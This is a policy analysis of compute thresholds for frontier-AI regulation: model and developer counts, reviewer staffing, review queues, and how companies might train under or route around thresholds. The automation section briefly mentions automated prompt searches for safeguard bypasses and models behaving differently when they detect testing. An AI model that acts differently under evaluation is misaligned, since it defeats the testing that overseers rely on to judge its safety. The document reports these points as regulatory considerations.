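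The staff will also have other work. The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would give the AI Office further duties, including sole supervision of some AI systems whose developers also made the underlying model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls the office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is close to the middle case's 156 people for 10^25, which includes the 70 test builders, although the two figures describe different jobs.

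The American and British institutes have each tested roughly 15 models a year. Together they have tested at most about 30 different models a year, and probably fewer, since both concentrate on the leading American developers. An international body with a threshold of 10^25 would need to review four times as many in 2028.

Hiring the reviewers and test builders would be harder than funding them. With the middle estimate of review hours and a 10^25 threshold, reviewers would cost about $30 million a year and test builders another $25 million, together less than AISI's budget of roughly $88 million. But AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the government struggles to recruit people who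 could easily earn more elsewhere.

The AI Office has had the same trouble. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, but the jobs of head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser were still vacant, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the office was seeking another 53 people that November. By mid-2026 it had only "more than 140" staff. An international body would recruit from the same small group of people, and every evaluator it hired from AISI or the AI Office would reduce the capacity of the national reviews it might want to rely on.

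### Queues and delay

Even a body with enough reviewers would hold models up. The average number of reviews open at any time is

reviews per year × length of each review in years

With 32 reviews a year lasting three months each, eight are open at any time. With the 120 reviews in the 2028 example, 30 would be open at any time.

Eight teams, each handling one review at a time, would be enough for 32 reviews a year only if applications arrived at regular intervals and every review took exactly three months. In practice both will vary, so teams will sometimes sit idle and never make up the lost time. Erlang C, a standard queueing formula, gives the average wait before a review begins, assuming that applications arrive at random and that the length of a review varies widely around three months.

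| Review teams | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|
| 8 | Grows without limit |
| 9 | 2 months |
| 10 | 19 days |
| 12 | 3 days |

A small body needs 25% to 50% more capacity than its average workload requires. A larger body needs proportionally less spare capacity, because some developers' busy periods are partly offset by others' quiet ones.

Releases also come in clusters, because developers respond to each other and to new chips, so waits would be longer than the formula gives. If half of the year's 32 applications arrived in one quarter, 16 reviews would be open at the end of that quarter. With ten teams, six of those applications would be waiting for a reviewer.

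A three-month review of every model would last twice as long as Anthropic's six-week delay to its next frontier model. That delay was unusual enough to make the news, though Anthropic's chief executive said he might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Requiring two reviews, one before training and one before release, would add six months. An American executive order from June 2026 asks developers for up to 30 days' access to certain models before their first release to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

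Waiting to start training can be expensive too. A developer that rented 29,000 H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP and left them idle for three months would pay $95 million to $190 million, nearly as much as for the run itself. A sensible developer wouldn't leave them idle, but it might have to reserve the chips without knowing when it could start. Applying early would help, but it would also lead to more applications for runs that never happen.

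Putting more people on each review shortens it without changing the total hours. A 1,000-hour review takes 2.5 people three months, or seven or eight people 30 days. Adding people doesn't shorten some parts of a review, such as waiting for a developer to answer questions or revise its safety case.

Developers can also avoid a slow regulator by releasing their models elsewhere. Lidiard and colleagues at GovAI note in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) that companies have sometimes released frontier models late in those markets, or not at all. A treaty that covered every major market would remove that option, but a slow treaty body would give countries a reason not to join.

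### Reducing the work per model

Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either increase their capacity and lighten the rules for less risky models, or exclude some models altogether. A treaty body has a few other options. The table applies each separately to the 10^25 threshold in 2028, starting from the middle estimate of review hours.

| Change | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 86 |
| Middle-level review only within a factor of ten of the largest run, low-level review for the rest | 34 |
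| Two 1,000-hour reviews of each developer a year, plus a 100-hour check for each of the 120 reviews | 33–51 |
| National bodies do the reviews, and the treaty body repeats one in five and reads the rest | 23 |
| Automation halves all the hours | 43 |

The savings overlap, so a body that made all of these changes couldn't simply multiply them together.

**Tiers.** The first change is to give a full review only to new models within a factor of ten of the largest run, for which Kumar and Manning's median is 15 or 16 a year. The other 33 or so in 2028 would get only a paper check. This is the easiest way to reduce the workload, and it puts the most effort into the models least like anything reviewers have seen before. But it relies on compute to identify the dangerous models. In Kumar and Manning's central case, the largest run of 2028 is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, so a model of 10^27 FLOP would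 get the lighter review. Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models trained on less than a tenth of that. A body with tiers would need the power to move a model up if its test results or its developer's record raised concerns.

**Reviewers could use one safety file per developer**, because much of what they need to know, such as how the company secures its weights and monitors its systems, is the same for all of its models. The range in the table assumes 20 to 35 developers above 10^25 at the end of 2028. Anthropic set some precedent for this approach in the safety report covered by METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where it argued that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls for regular outside assessments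 of the risks from developers' internal use of AI. Such assessments would also cover internal models, which a body that reviews only releases would miss.

The difficulty is knowing when a new model no longer fits the old file. Anthropic wrote a separate report for Claude Opus 4.6 less than four months after METR's 2025 review, so a file may not last long. Someone also has to decide whether each new model is within the file's scope. The developer knows the most about this but also has the most to gain from saying yes. California's SB 53 takes a similar approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that under this law companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. The EU says it will place more trust in companies that sign its code of practice and send more requests for information to those that don't. Both approaches need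 a regulator with enough skilled people to notice when a company's account is wrong.

**National reviews** give the largest saving in the table, but they mostly move the work to national governments. They also make the treaty depend on a few of those governments, above all the United States, where most of the developers are. The American testing body is in poor shape for this role. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that it had changed its name to CAISSI and that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

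Other governments would have trouble checking the American reviews. The June executive order bases its assessments on a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). AISI also keeps much of its research private. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a review by the other that it can't read. NIST notes that CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, but only after its release. National reviews could work for a group of allies that already share information. For a treaty between rivals, repeating one review in five is probably not enough.

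**Automation.** Computers already do much of the testing. AISI's team uses an algorithm that sends a model thousands of prompts to find one that gets past its safeguards. Working out what the results mean is slower. IFP says evaluators have to experiment to find the setup that brings out a model's full ability, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. AI models could do some of that reading, and they have improved so much that assuming the hours will halve by 2028 may be too cautious.

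But faster testing is useful only while the tests can still distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, a problem AISI is studying. A body that automated its tests would still need people to develop new ones as the old ones became too easy, and at the pace of 2026 that work could take up much of the time saved.

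## Which models and developers each threshold would cover

Moving a threshold changes what kind of model and company falls under it, as well as how many. This table brings together the estimates for four thresholds:

| Line (FLOP) | Largest known run of 2026, as a multiple of the line | New models, 2026 | New models, 2028 | Developers, December 2026 | Developers, end of 2028 | Countries, end of 2028 |
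|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 900 | 23–43 | 26–55 | 30–60 | 60–120 | 10–25 |
| 10^25 | 90 | 15–28 | 19–41 | 15–25 | 20–35 | 5–10 |
| 10^26 | 9 | 7–14 | 11–26 | 3–6 | 8–20 | 2–4 |
| 10^27 | 0.9 | 0 or 1 | 3–11 | 0 or 1 | 2–5 | 1 or 2 |

The model counts come from the formula derived from Kumar and Manning's assumptions. They are based on GPT-6 Astra as the largest training run of 2026 and on the two slower-growth cases for 2028. Kumar and Manning's own medians for 2028 are higher. The counts at 10^24 are too low, perhaps by a lot, because Epoch AI's database misses many models of that size. The 2028 figures for developers and countries at 10^27 are guesses based on which ones are above 10^26 now.

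Which models a threshold wrongly includes or misses depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to review the models most likely to be dangerous, a threshold of 10^24 includes many models that reviewers don't need to see, such as national language models that cost a million or two to train and are weaker than models anyone can download. It also includes large weather and biology models, unless the rule covers only general-purpose models. It misses very few frontier models, but it does miss small models distilled from large ones.

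The models that a 10^25 FLOP threshold would cover unnecessarily are mostly old. GPT-4, for example, will always be above the threshold. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match GPT-4 at the end of 2026 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and that model would be exempt at both 10^25 and 10^24. A 10^25 threshold also would not cover DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the frontier when it came out.

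A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover few models that don't belong above it, though Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 are already outdated. The larger problem is that, according to Anthropic, it would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates suggest it would also miss every Chinese model.

A threshold of 10^27 might have covered no models in 2026. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is just below it, but if that estimate is as accurate as Epoch AI's benchmark method, there is a 46% chance that the true figure was above it. A threshold this high could work as a cap on future training runs, but it can't help choose which current models to review.

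### Lines that move

A regulator could instead set the threshold as a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold. In their example, the regulator notes the largest model at the start of a three-month period, and the rules then apply to every model trained during that period with more than a tenth of that model's compute.

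Their forecasts for the number of new models each year, with 90% intervals, are:

| Distance from the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of about 3 | 6 [3–14] | 7 [2–16] | 8 [3–15] | 8 [3–17] |
| Within a factor of 10 | 14 [7–25] | 15 [6–29] | 16 [7–31] | 15 [7–35] |
| Within a factor of about 30 | 20 [12–39] | 22 [11–46] | 24 [11–50] | 23 [11–55] |

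The medians barely change, which would make staffing much easier to plan, but that stability follows from the assumptions. In the formula, the number of models within a given factor of the largest run depends only on the largest model share, so it can't grow unless that share changes. A share of 0.3, which fits the 2026 evidence at least as well as the central 0.158, would cut the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run from 15 a year to eight.

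The historical counts are less steady, with 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in the years 2020 to 2023. Kumar and Manning's simulation of those years gave a median of 9 for 2021, less than half the actual count, although its interval of 5 to 34 included it. Their figure for 2024 is 31 because they fixed that year's largest run at GPT-4o's size, which was small compared with the year's total compute. A regulator with staff for 15 models a year would sometimes have to handle twice as many.

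Fixed, scheduled and frontier-connected lines all follow the same arithmetic:

yearly change in new models = (1 ÷ largest model share) × ln(growth of the largest run ÷ growth of the line)

The change is zero only if the line rises as fast as the largest run. Take a share of 0.158 and a largest run that grows 2.6-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The number of new models above each kind of line would be:

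| Rule | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | 14 | 20 | 26 |
| 10^26 in 2026, then doubles every year | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| 10^26 in 2026, then rises 4.6-fold a year | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| One tenth of the largest run | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The last line would rise from 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 to 2.3 × 10^26 in 2027 and 6.1 × 10^26 in 2028.

With a schedule, everyone knows the threshold years ahead, and nobody has to find out how much compute a rival's run used. But the treaty's drafters have to forecast growth. Someone writing a schedule in 2025 could reasonably have chosen 4.6-fold a year, the historical trend that Epoch AI used. That would put the threshold at 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP by 2028, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's compute, and halve the number of models under review. Doubling the threshold every year is safer. If growth is faster than expected, the regulator has to review a few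 more models than it planned for, which is better than missing most of them.

A frontier-connected threshold doesn't require a forecast, but it needs a trustworthy figure for the largest training run, which leading developers keep secret. One company can also move the threshold for everyone. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run before Grok-3 was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month and estimated at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have gone from well above the threshold to below it. The three-month rule would only have delayed this until the next period.

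Because the threshold depends on the largest training run so far, it can only rise. A developer whose planned run is below it when training starts will still be below it at the end, though a run that starts above it could end up below.

### Whether a rising line lets dangerous models go

Kumar and Manning say the choice between fixed and frontier-connected thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. The main objection to a threshold that rises with the frontier is that a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when another company trains a bigger one.

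Algorithmic progress strengthens the objection. In the example above, the one-tenth line reaches 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 2028, so a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP would be exempt. After two more years of threefold annual progress, that run would be equivalent to 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP at 2026 efficiency, or six times GPT-6 Astra's training compute. So the rule would exempt new models far more capable than any that reviewers had examined in 2026.

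California's SB 53 includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take up some of reviewers' limited time with models far smaller than the largest. Of the 26 new models it would cover in 2028, 11 would be trained with less than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Reviewers would probably learn less from the eleventh model of a familiar kind than from the first of a new kind, and new dangers should usually appear at the frontier first.

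That is a good argument about where to send reviewers, but it doesn't show that the exempt models are safe. It also assumes that reviewers can act on what they learn. If they find a dangerous capability in a frontier model, the rules must still cover the smaller models that acquire it a year or two later. The sensible compromise is to move only the threshold for full review, which takes the most regulator time, with the frontier. Duties that take little of the regulator's time, such as securing the weights and reporting incidents, can keep a fixed threshold. A ban's threshold can't move with the frontier, because the ban is meant to stop the frontier from moving.

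Another option is to stop using compute for some of these rules. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki for developers to adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Better algorithms let developers reach the same loss with less compute, so a limit based on loss would automatically account for algorithmic progress. Kaplan says developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, and he thinks a complete system would have to compensate for that and other drawbacks.

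### The 2026 dispute over 10^25

The main proposal to lower an American threshold came from a developer. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommended in June that the US government regulate companies developing models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The rules would apply only if the company also earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

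Anthropic reasons that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. It suggests that governments may eventually want a threshold based on capabilities, and that an agency should review the criteria at least once a year. The company's later disclosure about its own training runs strengthens the case for a lower threshold.

Most of the duties in the framework apply to the developer as a whole. Each company would publish a risk report on all its models every six months and hire an independent evaluator to examine it. A new model would need its own published assessment only if it was materially more capable than the company's earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. The amount of work would therefore depend mainly on the number of companies, so lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would add much less work than one would expect from the model counts.

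According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic took a confidential draft bill to Congress in October, and a spokesperson said it represented the June proposals. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The lower threshold would bring more models under scrutiny, but because of this limit the government could stop very few of them.

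David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has been the most prominent critic. He thinks some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but says it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the training compute of the leading models, and that compliance costs would give well-funded laboratories an edge over smaller ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

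Sacks is right about the distance, since GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 90 times the threshold. He is also right that a mid-sized company could reach 10^25 FLOP, but the size condition in Anthropic's framework would exempt that company. Anthropic's stated reason for limiting rules to established frontier developers is the same as Sacks's, to avoid burdening startups.

His word "eventually" is harder to dismiss. A startup that earned $60 million from AI and tripled its revenue every year would pass $500 million in two years. It would hardly be a small company, but it could still be much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and the fixed costs of compliance would take a larger share of its income than of theirs.

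### California's two reviews

California is reconsidering its rules in two separate processes, and only one of them is specifically about the definition that uses 10^26 FLOP.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law requires this review because more models could cross the threshold over time, bringing more developers under the law. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department took public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It must favour simple definitions that outsiders can verify and developers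 can apply before they start training.

A fixed threshold does well on all of these. A frontier-connected threshold is harder to verify because an outsider would need reliable compute figures for two models instead of one.

The department can only recommend changes. Lawmakers removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust a definition by regulation (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), so any new threshold needs a new law. By contrast, the EU's AI Office can raise or lower its threshold, as Kumar and Manning point out. California's threshold is therefore closer to a fixed one than its yearly review suggests.

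The other process produced a broader set of proposals on 18 November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for state-set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, and emergency shutdown powers. The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their successors. The announcement's main recommendations do not include a new compute threshold.

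If "all AI companies" is meant literally, the baseline standards would apply regardless of training compute, even to the many companies that build products on models they didn't train. The standards seem more likely to vary with the size of the model or company, in which case the state would still need to set a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

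### What a size condition does to the count

The size a developer must reach to be covered has been rising. Anthropic's earlier transparency proposal suggested covering developers with about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. California's bill also started at $100 million, but lawmakers raised the figure to $500 million in response to opponents.

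The two schemes now use the same revenue figure differently. In California, according to the National Law Review, any company that has trained or begun training a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a transparency report and report safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in revenue have further duties. In Anthropic's framework, a company that doesn't meet the size condition has no duties.

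At 10^25, eight of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would almost certainly have met the size condition: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, ByteDance and Huawei. Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu probably would not have, and Aramco is very large but earns its money from oil. Without these four, the threshold would still have covered 26 of the 33 models, because large companies release more models each.

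Applying those proportions to December 2026 gives 10 to 17 developers above 10^25 and 12 to 22 new models a year. This estimate is a reasonable guess because the newcomers include both large companies such as Alibaba and small laboratories such as MiniMax.

| Line (FLOP) | Developers, December 2026 | Developers that also meet the size condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 30–60 | 12–25 |
| 10^25 | 15–25 | 10–17 |
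| 10^26 | 3–6 | 3–6 |

The figure for 10^24 is the roughest, and is based on the assumption that most developers between 10^24 and 10^25 are small. If so, lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 would add few developers, because the size condition would exclude most of the new ones. The condition excludes no known developers at 10^26, because they are all rich.

A size condition makes more sense in a national law than in a treaty, because a government laboratory has no revenue and may keep its budget secret. A company could also escape the rule by putting its training runs in a small subsidiary, unless the rule counts the whole corporate group. Exempting small organisations would leave a gap in a treaty meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model. If the treaty is instead meant to make good use of reviewers' time, the exemption is probably the easiest way to reduce the number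 of cases at 10^25.

### How developers would respond

Kumar and Manning warn that their forecasts could be too high, because the EU and US rules could make companies less willing to release models above the threshold.

A developer's simplest response to a threshold is to train just under it. Suppose review delays the release of a model above the threshold by three months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, rivals gain as much in that time as they would from 3^0.25, or about 1.3, times as much compute. A developer planning a run of up to 1.3 times the threshold would therefore lose less by shrinking the run than by waiting. The formula gives 6.3 × ln 1.3, or about two, new models a year in that range. With a six-month delay, the range extends to 1.7 times the threshold and contains three or four new models a year. For a threshold of 10^26 in 2026, that would be about an eighth of the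 14 new models in the central case with a three-month delay, and about a quarter with a six-month delay.

Some developers could report a figure below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP without shrinking the training run. With the 30% margin of error that the European Commission accepts, they could report a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP as 9.1 × 10^25.

A regulator can detect this kind of avoidance if it also collects reports on models below the threshold. Without avoidance, about four new models a year should fall between half the threshold and the threshold. If ten do, developers are probably aiming for that range. MIRI's draft treaty would provide the data, because it requires reports from 10^22 FLOP upwards.

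Developers could also split a run between companies so that no modification reaches the cutoff in the EU's one-third test. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and three others in turn each add just under a third of the total so far. The final model would have taken about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold, but none of the three would have become responsible for a new model. The Commission could still intervene, since the test is only indicative. Aguirre's stricter rule, which adds up all the compute in a model's history, would cover this model but also hobbyists' variants.

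A rule against splitting the product is harder to write. A developer could train ten specialised models with 8 × 10^25 FLOP each and send each question to the most suitable one. Together they would use 8 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as GPT-6 Astra, with no model above 10^26. The ten together would probably be less capable than one large model, which makes splitting a less attractive way to avoid review. Assessing the whole developer, as Anthropic proposes, would cover all ten.

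Distillation is likely to matter more, because developers already have good commercial reasons to do it. If the rule covers only released models and ignores the compute used to train the models they were distilled from, a company that keeps its largest model for internal use could have all of its products exempt. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by requiring risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the released ones. It also calls for channels through which developers can warn the government and each other about outsiders who distil their models without permission. Such an outsider could build a model with some of the abilities of one above the threshold using a fraction of the compute, and a compute threshold would not detect it.

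Finally, developers could respond to a threshold by moving to places where it doesn't apply. Kumar and Manning note that neither the EU nor the US would regulate a model that a company trains and releases only in other jurisdictions. A treaty's coverage would depend on which countries stayed out. Going by developers' home countries, a treaty without China would have covered 29 of the 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, and one without the United States would have covered seven. Companies would also have a reason to move to whichever country had not joined.

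backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. A commenter replied that if frontier models need less compute than people thought, covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed and a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If they take 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, the cluster that inspectors have to find could be a tenth of the size.
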